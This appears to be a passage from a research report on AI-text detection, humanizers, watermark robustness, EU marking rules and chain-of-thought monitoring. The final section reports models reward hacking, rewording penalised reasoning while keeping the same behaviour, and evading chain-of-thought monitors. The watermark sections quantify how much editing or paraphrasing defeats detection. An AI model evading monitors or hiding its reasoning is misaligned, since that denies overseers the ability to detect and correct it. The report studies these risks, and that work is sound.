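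| Classifier | Original | Light rewrite | Heavy rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 |

Across both collections, light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of ten comparisons. Baidya and colleagues write that there were no exceptions, but their table shows DistilBERT's score falling in one. They suggest that scores rose because the small model that did the rewriting added its own patterns to ChatGPT's. Some of the increases are tiny, so it is safer to conclude that light rewriting generally made the text no harder to detect.

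Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC in eight of the ten comparisons, though most of the text remained detectable. DistilBERT flagged 67.5% of the answers, down from 99.5%, while RoBERTa still flagged 91%. Baidya and colleagues conclude that heavy rewriting moved texts towards the uncertain middle of the scale.

But their figures suggest that BERT, at least, remained confident that most of the AI answers were written by AI, and became confident that about one in eight was human. If its scores had drifted towards 0.5, its average squared error on these answers would be well below its average error, because squaring turns 0.5 into 0.25. Its average error was actually 0.130, and the Brier scores in the table (a measure of squared error) imply an average squared error of about 0.127. The two can be that close only if nearly every score was near 0 or 1.

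All of this involved older models, and a more capable rewriter might have hidden more. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of who wrote the first draft. The best detectors in their test caught 91% to 94% of unedited model text. They still caught 78% to 83% after the same model reworded its own text, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had reworded.

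A model reworded both the AI drafts and the human drafts, so its wording alone can't explain the large difference in detection between them. Something from the first drafts must have survived. It could be something deep, such as the choice and order of ideas, or it could be phrases that the rewriting model left unchanged.

### What commercial humanizers change

Humanizers are supposed to change how a text sounds without changing its meaning. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested whether 11 commercial tools do this. They used a program to check whether the tools' October 2026 rewrites of AI-written essays, emails and articles changed any numbers, names or quoted passages.

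Twenty of the texts contained at least one such detail. Each tool altered or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of them. The tools changed or dropped most quoted passages, but many of these were sample sentences or rhetorical questions, where rewording does little harm. If only numbers and names are counted, the tools altered 11% to 58% of the texts.

The program missed some errors and reported a few that weren't there. In one text, advice to rest for two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before. The program counted the number as preserved because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the rewrite.

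Across seven commercial detectors, the average probability that a human wrote the text ranged from 0.13 for one tool's output to 0.96 for another's. Tools that fooled detectors more often tended to preserve fewer details, but with only 11 tools the pattern could be due to chance. The two tools worst at avoiding detection still altered about half of the texts.

Wang and colleagues had no human texts of the same kinds to compare with the commercial output, so they ran a separate detection test on 92 passages published by US federal agencies. They told AI models to rewrite each passage in stereotypical AI prose, with openings like "Furthermore" and long, even sentences, but no dashes. An openly available humanizer with 12 billion parameters then rewrote those drafts. The table shows how well five detectors separated the original human passages from each kind of AI text:

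| Detector | AUROC, AI drafts | AUROC, humanized drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| RoBERTa detector | 0.435 | 0.661 |

Jev is a general model that gives a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. It had no training specific to this test and was given a single question about who had written the text. Its score of 0.864 shows that the humanizer left a good deal of evidence. Someone who had tried only the other four detectors might have concluded that most of that evidence was gone.

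But Jev also flagged 24% of the human passages as AI at its default threshold, compared with 80% of the humanized ones. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it caught 57% of the humanized passages, while the other detectors caught 5% to 20%. Wang and colleagues set those thresholds on the same texts they were testing, so performance in ordinary use would probably be worse. Some of the agencies' passages date from 2026 and may have been written with help from AI, so some of the apparent false positives may have been correct.

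Humanizing made the text harder for Jev to recognise but easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Before humanizing, those two had scored only 0.39 and 0.37 on the drafts by 2026 models, which means they usually rated the AI version as more human than the original. The cause is unknown. Wang and colleagues ruled out line breaks, but the instruction to write flat, abstract prose may have contributed.

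Jev's advantage may also be limited to this kind of text. In a pilot with 30 texts, some from the commercial tools, the two predictability detectors did about as well as Jev. A claim that edited text is "undetectable" therefore means little without the name of the detector and the kind of writing.

### Telling which model wrote a text

Identifying which model wrote a text is a stricter test of what survives editing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set. Random guessing would pick the right chatbot 20% of the time.

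| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The remaining words in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Removing all punctuation, including em dashes and the commas and colons that might have replaced them, lowered the classifier's accuracy by only two points. The classifier still did well when the words were in random order, so much of the signal clearly comes from vocabulary. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier also worked on Chinese translations, which contain almost none of the English words.

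Paraphrasing or translating an answer keeps its content and level of detail. Sun and colleagues had a chatbot describe how models' answers differ, and it described ChatGPT's as detailed and Claude's as more concise. A model's recognisable style therefore seems to include the content and detail of its answers, which a list of banned words wouldn't change.

Changing the prompt also made little difference. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller open models to write plain text without bold, lists or other formatting, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

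These results show that information about the model survives, but not that an existing detector would find it. The researchers retrained the classifier after each change, so it could learn whatever clues were left. The chatbots also date from 2024. Telling five known models apart is easier than recognising AI text from an unknown source.

Training can remove these differences. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same conversations with ChatGPT, a classifier identified which model had written a text only 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and over 96% for two separately developed assistants. Fine-tuning can also create differences. When they trained two copies of one Qwen model on answers from different assistants, a classifier identified the right copy 98.9% of the time. So a model's recognisable habits come largely from its post-training text,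 and training on enough text from another source can replace them.

Rewriting can also make one model's text pass for another's. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, trained a model to rewrite one model's news summaries so that classifiers would attribute them to another. It succeeded 70.2% of the time against classifiers it had never had access to. Attribution can therefore be very accurate on untouched text and still be wrong about text that someone has deliberately disguised.

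### Human readers

People who often write with AI can be very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave five such people 300 nonfiction articles, half of them written by AI. Their majority vote was wrong on one article. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing were close to chance on the first 60 articles, flagging 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI.

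For the last 60 articles, the researchers asked the five experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled these into a guidebook, and instructed OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that avoided them. The experts' majority verdict was still right every time. GPTZero caught 47% of the AI articles. GPT-4o, which was given the same guidebook and told to look for its clues, caught one of the 30.

So the guidebook contained only part of what the experts could recognise. They mentioned vocabulary less often when explaining correct verdicts on these articles, but other signs remained. For example, the model had stopped inventing names and now often quoted real people, but it gave them titles such as "Dr." far more often than human journalists do.

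The majority verdict hides large differences between the five experts. One caught none of the AI articles in the last round after deciding that contractions and slang were signs of a human author. Another caught 90% but wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles. The study tested only five experts, on models from 2024, so it shows that some people can recognise AI articles, but not how many can or how well they would do with newer models.

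A weaker experiment suggests readers may notice things that standard measurements miss. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned roughly half of them that a detector would check the result. When judges compared a piece by a warned writer with one by an unwarned writer, they chose the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. The two groups' texts didn't differ in vocabulary, sentence structure or any other feature Tabach measured. But the 1,999 comparisons reused only 41 texts, so a few unusually natural pieces by warned writers could account for the result.

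Outside experiments, readers don't always cite features of the text when they judge it to be AI-written. In December 2025, roughly 80% of the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for tagging suspected AI writing mentioned a feature of the text, according to Morgenstern and colleagues. By September 2026 the share was below 20%. From July onwards, most reasons cited a noticeboard where editors coordinate AI clean-up, often with only a link. The editors may well have examined those pages carefully, but we can't tell from these reasons what they saw.

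### Removing the markers that students named

For *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026), psychology students wrote short chat messages in German, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 imitated them. The students commented on what still sounded like AI, and AI models revised the messages again to remove it. Six open models and their post-trained versions then judged whether a person or an AI had written each message.

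The revision made almost no difference. Each model's AUROC for the revised messages was within 0.04 of its AUROC for the unrevised ones.

This doesn't show that the revised messages were as recognisable as before, because most of the models were bad at the task to begin with, and several did worse than chance. Laubrock's lens-model analysis suggests this was because most of the post-trained models treated long words and a high proportion of nouns as signs of AI, but in these messages the AI relied more on verbs than the students did. The markers that the students had named, such as dashes and perfect capitalisation, were also poor clues in messages that Laubrock had cut to 25 words.

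A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs could still separate the human messages from the AI ones, including the revised ones, with an AUROC of about 0.89. The same kind of classifier scored at least 0.99 on a set of newspaper articles, where the revision step had targeted nine features that students had named, including dashes, lists of exactly three items and "not only … but also". That set also contained unrevised AI articles, but the classifier could hardly have scored that high if it had often mistaken the revised ones for human writing.

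Laubrock also tested whether the clues carried over from one kind of text to another. A classifier trained on two Gemma models' internal activity for the newspaper articles tended to label AI chat messages as human and human ones as AI. At least some features that mark AI writing in newspaper articles therefore mark human writing in chats, so a single list of forbidden features would remove the wrong things from some kinds of writing.

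### The cost to people who write this way

Any marker that readers and detectors associate with AI also appears in some people's ordinary writing. When the experts in Russell and colleagues' study mistook human writing for AI text, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair concerns people writing in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English test. One detector flagged nearly 98% of them, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), while the detectors rarely misjudged essays by native speakers. The usual explanation is that learners tend to choose common words, which gives their writing low perplexity, meaning that it is predictable like a chatbot's.

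Those detectors are now old. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin has since reported that its own detector treats the two groups differently only in texts of under 300 words. The paper describes anecdotal evidence that readers and detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI. It points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, while a detector returns only a verdict and a score. An accused writer therefore has nothing specific to check or dispute.

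Formal writing can also look AI-generated to detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero gave higher scores to research abstracts with more long words and more academic vocabulary. Professional editing, which second-language authors are usually advised to pay for, has an unpredictable effect on detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic texts before and after editing by a professional service. Editing lowered the scores from some of the 13 detectors and raised the scores from others, and for seven of them the change was large enough to matter in practice.

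*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) reports that dialect and informality also affect detector results. Its figures are hard to interpret because they give precision and recall for human texts alone, and both measures normally require AI texts as well. Basu, Zhang and Raheja also work for the company behind the writing tool Grammarly. The results are some evidence that detectors treat groups of writers differently, but they are a poor guide to how often people are falsely accused.

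Accusing someone of using AI can do harm whether or not anyone believes the accusation. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students an exchange about ghosting in which one person dismisses the other's nuanced reply with "this feels very chatgpt". Several students took this as a way to shut the other person down, not as a claim about who had written the reply. Morgenstern and colleagues also describe becoming "hyper-aware of every em dash" and every list of three while writing their own paper.

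The pressure to avoid em dashes may increasingly fall on the wrong people. In Freeburg's tests, GPT-5.4 used fewer em dashes by default than the average human essayist in the comparison sample. A reader who still treats the dash as proof of AI would miss much of that model's writing and suspect people who have always used dashes.

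## Watermark evaluations: a signal that does not depend on style

Ordinary detectors look for ways AI writing happens to differ from human writing. A watermark is a pattern that a company deliberately adds to a model's choice of tokens so that its own software can later detect it. The pattern depends on a secret key, not on em dashes, clichés or tone, so a watermark test can show whether a text is still traceable after someone has cleaned up its style.

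### Counting the favoured tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the standard scheme. Before each token, software uses the preceding token and the key to select a fixed share of the vocabulary. It adds a small bonus to the logits of the selected tokens, and the model then draws its next token as usual. The selection might include "grey" but not "overcast" after "was", and the reverse after "and".

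Anyone with the key can rebuild these lists from the text alone and count how many of its tokens were favoured. A follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), gives the test as

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary favoured at each step, and s is the number of favoured tokens in the text. Someone writing without the key should use about γT of them by chance, and z measures how many standard deviations the count is above that. A common threshold is 4, which about one unmarked text in 30,000 would exceed by chance.

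Suppose a text has 200 tokens and the key favours a quarter of the vocabulary. By chance, the text would contain an average of 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If it contains 110, the z-score is about 9.8.

If an editor replaces 20 scattered words, each one token long, every replacement also changes the list for the next token, so up to 40 positions return to the chance rate. Those 40 contribute about 10 favoured tokens and the other 160 still contribute 88, for a total of 98. This gives a z of about 7.8, still far above the threshold. The editor would have to replace about 59 scattered words, nearly 30% of the text, to bring z down to 4.

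Replacing em dashes has even less effect. GPT-4.1, which used them most often in Freeburg's tests, would put one or two in a passage of this length, and replacing two would lower z only to about 9.6.

A style rule that acts before the model selects a token weakens the watermark only if it leaves the model with fewer good alternatives. The watermark key influences the choice among the tokens that remain likely, so if a model never writes "delve", its choice between "explore" and "examine" still carries the signal. But rewriting the whole text afterwards replaces nearly every token, so the count of tokens the key favours falls back towards chance.

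The formula also assumes that each position is separate evidence, which isn't true when a text repeats phrases. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) therefore counts each distinct pair of token and context only once.

### How SynthID-Text leaves habits alone

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' bonus slightly distorts the model's probabilities, but Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text has a mode that avoids this. The company announced the method for its Gemini chatbot in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), and *Nature* published a paper on it later that year.

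Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine every candidate's score, and the higher-scoring one in each pair advances. In the published version, the scores are 0 or 1, and ties are broken at random.

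Suppose a sentence could continue with "grey" or "overcast", each with a probability of 0.5, and a one-round tournament between two candidates decides which word is used. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its probability rises to 0.75. After different preceding words, the probability of "grey" may instead fall to 0.25, if the scores are reversed, or stay at 0.5, if they are equal. Averaged over all possible scores, "grey" keeps its original probability. But the winning word's score averages 0.625 instead of 0.5, and a detector with the key can pick up that difference over many tokens.

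In this mode, a watermark shouldn't make a model use more or fewer em dashes on average. Nature Asia reports that an evaluation of about 20 million Gemini responses suggested no loss of quality, which fits this. Nemecek and colleagues had two open models answer 500 questions with and without the watermark, then generated a second unmarked answer to each. For Gemma-2-9B, the watermark changed the content of an answer no more than running the model again did, with a similarity score of 0.946 between marked and unmarked answers and 0.945 between the two unmarked answers. On programming problems, the watermark made no measurable difference to Gemma's accuracy but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 3.1 percentage points.

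However, a watermark with one fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, which matters to anyone who objects to the sameness of AI writing.

### How much editing a watermark survives

Real watermarks are often weaker than the one in the worked example. The table shows how often detectors found two real watermarks in unedited prose at a 1% false positive rate. The figures for textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, come from the company's own tests of psychology text, which Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

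| Watermark | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text on two open models (Nemecek and colleagues) | 39% | 56–59% |
| textGrain (OpenAI, via Rijo) | about 80% | about 95% |

These rates don't show which method is better, because the models, texts and detectors all differed. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores, and a trained detector might have found more. Detection was much harder in code, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57. There are fewer ways to write a correct line of code, and at least a quarter of the samples were identical with and without the watermark.

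OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed, whereas the same change in the worked example would still leave z at about 4.9. Much of the gap comes from the worked example's stronger original signal. If detection scores are roughly normal, detecting 80% of watermarked texts with a 1% false positive rate corresponds to an average z of about 3.2, compared with 9.8 in the worked example. At that weaker strength, replacing two dashes in a 200-token text would lower detection only from 80% to about 78%, but replacing 20 scattered words would lower it to about 58%. So a few cosmetic changes leave even a weak watermark largely intact, but a long list of banned words could make it much harder to detect in a short text.

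The effect of each replacement also depends on how many preceding tokens the key uses. The open version of SynthID-Text tested in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) uses four, so one replacement can disturb five positions. With that setting, the 20 replacements in the worked example would lower z to about 4.9 instead of 7.8.

In other tests, watermarks survived much heavier editing. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (2026) reports detection rates of 88% to 98% even when only 28% to 35% of the marked positions remained.

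OpenAI's method gives up some of this robustness to preserve variety. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compare it with an older scheme, Gumbel-max, in which the key settles each choice completely. They suppose that a text has n tokens, that a fraction n^(−p) of them keep the watermark after editing, and that the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks as n^(−q). For long texts, detection is possible when

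Gumbel-max: 2p + q < 1

textGrain: 2p + 2q < 1

If q is 1/4, p must be below 3/8 for Gumbel-max and below 1/4 for textGrain. Ignoring constants, that means about 3% of the watermark must survive in a text of 10,000 tokens for Gumbel-max, and 10% for textGrain. The textGrain condition applies to its basic version, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that other designs can preserve randomness with less loss of detectability.

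Rewriting a whole text severely weakens most token watermarks. In two of the settings in *SAMark* (2026), a detector found the SynthID-Text watermark in at least 99% of unedited texts but only 23% to 53% of paraphrased ones. In *VOW* (2026), paraphrasing did far more damage than replacing words with synonyms, and none of the schemes tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri write in *Watermarking* (2026) that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their edits to remove it.

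Some newer methods put the signal in larger units than tokens. *AliMark* (2026) marks whole sentences so that the signal is more likely to survive a paraphrase. Detection of SAMark's watermark barely fell when the rewriting became more aggressive, while detection of SynthID-Text fell from 23.8% to 10.4%. If such methods work in practice, even a completely restyled text could remain traceable.

### Looking for a watermark without the key

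A watermark is hard to find even with an experiment designed to detect it, whereas a reader can learn to spot a pattern like "not X, but Y". Desyatirikov asked Claude models to write a sentence that ended with a 40-digit number and one of four fruits. Only the last digit of the number varied. If the model had a watermark, a given last digit should make it favour the same fruit however the sentence began.

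Ten earlier versions of the test found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had said was watermarked. The final version found a large shift, but Desyatirikov's advance plan required calling the result inconclusive because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more than others. An unwatermarked Qwen model showed a shift of about the same size.

Claude Sonnet 5 provided better evidence. In September 2026, before Anthropic listed it as watermarked, the share of answers naming its most common fruit varied by 12 percentage points between digits. In November, after it was listed, the share varied by 47 points on the same prompts, in a pattern much like Fable's. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also listed by then but showed no such change, which Desyatirikov couldn't explain.

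### Style and traceability come apart

A text without an AI style can still carry a watermark. Someone may have deleted the dashes and clichés from a long watermarked answer, or a developer may have trained the model not to produce them and watermarked its output.

Conversely, an unmarked model might paraphrase a watermarked essay and leave it full of "pivotal" and "tapestry". Ordinary detectors might still flag it, as the best ones in Perrone and Romano's test usually did with reworded AI text. In both cases, someone who judged the text's origin by its style would be misled.

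Human writing can also acquire a watermark. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic explains that a translation by Claude carries one because Claude chooses every word. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), press officers who use Claude to tidy their own drafts could watermark them too. If Claude corrects only the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A detected watermark therefore shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

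None of this is evidence about a model's tendencies. SynthID-Text acts when the model chooses each token and doesn't change its weights, so a company can switch it on or off without making the model any less likely to flatter users or invent sources. A flattering answer is still flattering after editing destroys its watermark. If the watermark survives a style rule, enough of the original token choices remain to detect it, but the rule may still have changed the model.

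One partial exception is research cited by Desyatirikov, in which a model learned a watermark by training on marked text. That model would favour the marked tokens even with no watermarking software running, so the pattern would be a tendency. But it wouldn't be evidence of how flattering or accurate the model is.

Watermarks could help explain why "delve" became less common in scientific papers. If journals could test papers for watermarks, they could estimate how many authors use AI without relying on vocabulary, then count "delve" only in the watermarked papers. They would miss papers whose authors had rewritten most of the AI text, and they would still need the model's unedited output to tell the model's habits from the authors' editing.

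### Marking duties in law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026. The later date comes from an amending law, which *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

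The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how providers can comply. It covers text, and marking should be effective and robust "as far as technically feasible". Around 190 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens because watermarking can affect quality in very short texts. A text just above that threshold could still be hard to trace, based on Nemecek and colleagues' figures.

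The Act doesn't require a mark when AI only assists with standard editing, but CREATe, a British university research centre, notes that it doesn't forbid one either. Article 50(4) separately requires those who use AI to label deepfakes and some text published to inform the public, with special provisions for human review. Most AI text needs only the machine-readable mark, so a company could comply while training its model to avoid every pattern on Wikipedia's list.

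Anthropic applies its version of SynthID-Text worldwide. By early December, its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, listed 19 models that support it. Six older ones may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes certain sampling settings. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and that API customers anywhere could opt in. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

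Few people can check for either company's watermark. OpenAI accepts applications for access from researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Most readers who wonder whether AI wrote a text can still rely only on its style and ordinary detectors.

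## Effects on oversight: what supervisors lose when wording is cleaned up

Readers outside AI companies mostly use style to guess who wrote a text, but developers, auditors and editors also use it to find out what went wrong. An odd phrase or a burst of capital letters may be an oversight signal, which is anything in a model's text that helps people judge what the model is doing or why. Enforcing style rules can remove these signals along with the clutter.

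### When a marker is a symptom

People can sometimes trace a marker to its cause, as OpenAI traced the goblins to a faulty reward. If a company bans the word at the first complaint, the complaints stop and the company loses its main reason to look for the cause. The reward stays in place and may keep shaping the model in ways nobody has noticed.

This argument assumes that the marker carries information, meaning that it appears more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of which cite an invented source. A marker appears in 150 of the 1,000, and reviewers have time to check only those 150:

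| Marker | Faulty answers that contain it | Sound answers that contain it | Invented sources found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 60 |
| Decorative | 15 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 15 |

Without a marker, the reviewers would have to pick 150 answers at random and would find about 15 invented sources. Banning the informative marker therefore means they find about 45 fewer, and it makes no answer more truthful. Banning the decorative marker doesn't change how many they find.

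The argument also depends on the cause still being present. If developers have already corrected the reward and retrained the model, the marker is useful mainly for checking that the correction worked. But if the reward still favours the fault, training can make the fault more common while the marker count stays at zero, because an invented source is penalised only when it comes with the telltale phrase.

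Most entries on a typical style list look decorative by this test, but it is hard to know in advance which markers are safe to delete. An em dash doesn't indicate whether its sentence is true. The goblins didn't help with judging a single answer either, but they were very useful for judging the training behind all of them.

A filter that applies a style rule to finished text changes only the copy that users see, so the developer can keep the original and continue counting how often a habit appears. Training changes the original too, which leaves no instances to count. A developer who finds a habit irritating but doesn't yet understand it could filter it for users and delay training until someone has looked into the cause.

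### Rules for answers and rules for reasoning

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's reasoning can be more revealing than its answers. Developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless, so a harmless-looking answer is weak evidence that the model is harmless. During a reasoning model's main training, the reward usually depends on the final answer and not directly on the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as a plan to cheat. Models that misbehaved in tests have often written their intention in their reasoning first, with lines like "Let's hack".

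A second model can read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do this while OpenAI was training a more advanced model on coding tasks. GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal its reasoning partly because of how the model is built. While a model computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, has 36 layers. A calculation that needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow has to pass through the text. The model writes a token, and the next computation starts again at the first layer with that token as input. Korbak and colleagues argue that models must therefore use the chain of thought as working memory on hard enough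 tasks. On easier tasks, models may still write down their reasons, but they don't have to.

A style rule probably harms oversight most on easier tasks, where penalising a phrase could remove the only mention of a motive without making the task harder. In training experiments by Baker and colleagues (March 2025) and Skaf and colleagues (June 2025), models whose reasoning text was penalised reworded it but kept behaving the same way.

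Korbak and colleagues say that a model's reasoning might become a less faithful record of how it reaches its decisions if the reasoning is trained, for example, to be shorter, follow a certain style or avoid offensive content. Rules for answers can also affect the reasoning, because largely the same weights produce both. In Baldo and colleagues' fiction training, a new routine appeared in the reasoning even though the reward model was never given the reasoning. Human raters who can see the reasoning may also let its style affect their ratings.

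An instruction is much less likely to have this effect, at least in the models OpenAI has tested. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 problems, each with a rule about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The frontier models obeyed in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. A ban on "delve" in a system prompt would presumably be easier to obey than a ban on words the problem calls for, but these results suggest that most style instructions would leave the reasoning largely unchanged.

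### What developers have decided

After its experiments on penalised reasoning, OpenAI advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning of their most advanced models. The blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes the recommendation, which includes "leaving CoTs [chains of thought] unrestricted for monitoring". In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* said the company had put no direct pressure on the reasoning of either model.

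A drawback of that policy is that the reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's content policies. The model card therefore tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users. Monitors still get the original text, much as they would if an irritating phrase were filtered only from the copy shown to users.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well monitors can work from a model's reasoning, a property they call monitorability, and to publish the results. They also asked developers to consider monitorability when training and releasing models. If it fell during training, for example, developers might go back to an earlier version. The researchers made no recommendation on whether companies should show reasoning to users. Showing it would let more people spot problems, but it would also put companies under pressure to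 make the reasoning look safe.

Korbak and colleagues don't rule out training the reasoning. They think it could plausibly make models reason more safely, and they would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. They also warn that harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence of safety on tasks a model can do without writing anything down.

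OpenAI has since adopted some of these recommendations. In March 2026 it restated its commitment not to train the reasoning of its frontier models directly, and promised to report how well each new model could control its reasoning text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a long section on monitorability, including an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Ordinary engineering mistakes can also undermine a policy against training the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6. Exposure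 alone doesn't show how much the reasoning changed, but it makes a clean chain of thought from these models harder to interpret.

Reasoning text may also become less useful for reasons unrelated to style. Constantin (September 2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Pachocki and colleagues (November 2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. They expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

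They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make it easier for a model to control its reasoning. The March study had found the opposite for one small model trained on mathematics, whose control score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. So the effect probably depends on the model and the training. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

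Leaving a model's reasoning untrained can keep developers from distorting it, but can't make the model write down reasoning that it no longer needs to write. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training the reasoning with a reward for being informative. The paper distinguishes reasoning that omits relevant information, reasoning that includes it in a form nobody can easily understand, and clear reasoning that the monitor misjudges. It treats missing information as the most serious problem, since no monitor can recover it.

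The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information = uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

If a monitor thinks a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, the monitor's uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the model's reasoning changes those probabilities to 90% and 10%, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits of information. That figure would change if an edit removed the sentence that revealed the decision, but not if it removed only a decorative phrase.

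Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that this training made monitoring easier in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because of training that compressed the reasoning and in another because of training against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. Training on reasoning text therefore doesn't always hide what a model is doing, and the choice of reward matters a great deal. But the researchers haven't established how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

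### Hedges such as "probably"

Hedges like "I think" or "probably" are the oversight signal most people see most often. Style guides often discourage them because they make prose timid and wordy. As with any other marker, whether readers lose anything when hedges are removed depends on how well the hedges predict mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and adds "probably" to 20 of its answers. Ten of those 20 are right, as are 72 of the other 80. A reader who checks only the hedged answers finds 10 of the model's 18 mistakes. If a style rule removes the hedges, the reader can't tell which 20 to check, and checking 20 at random finds about four mistakes. A reader who still trusts every plain answer as much as before will be 90% confident in the 20 answers that used to be hedged, although only half of them are right.

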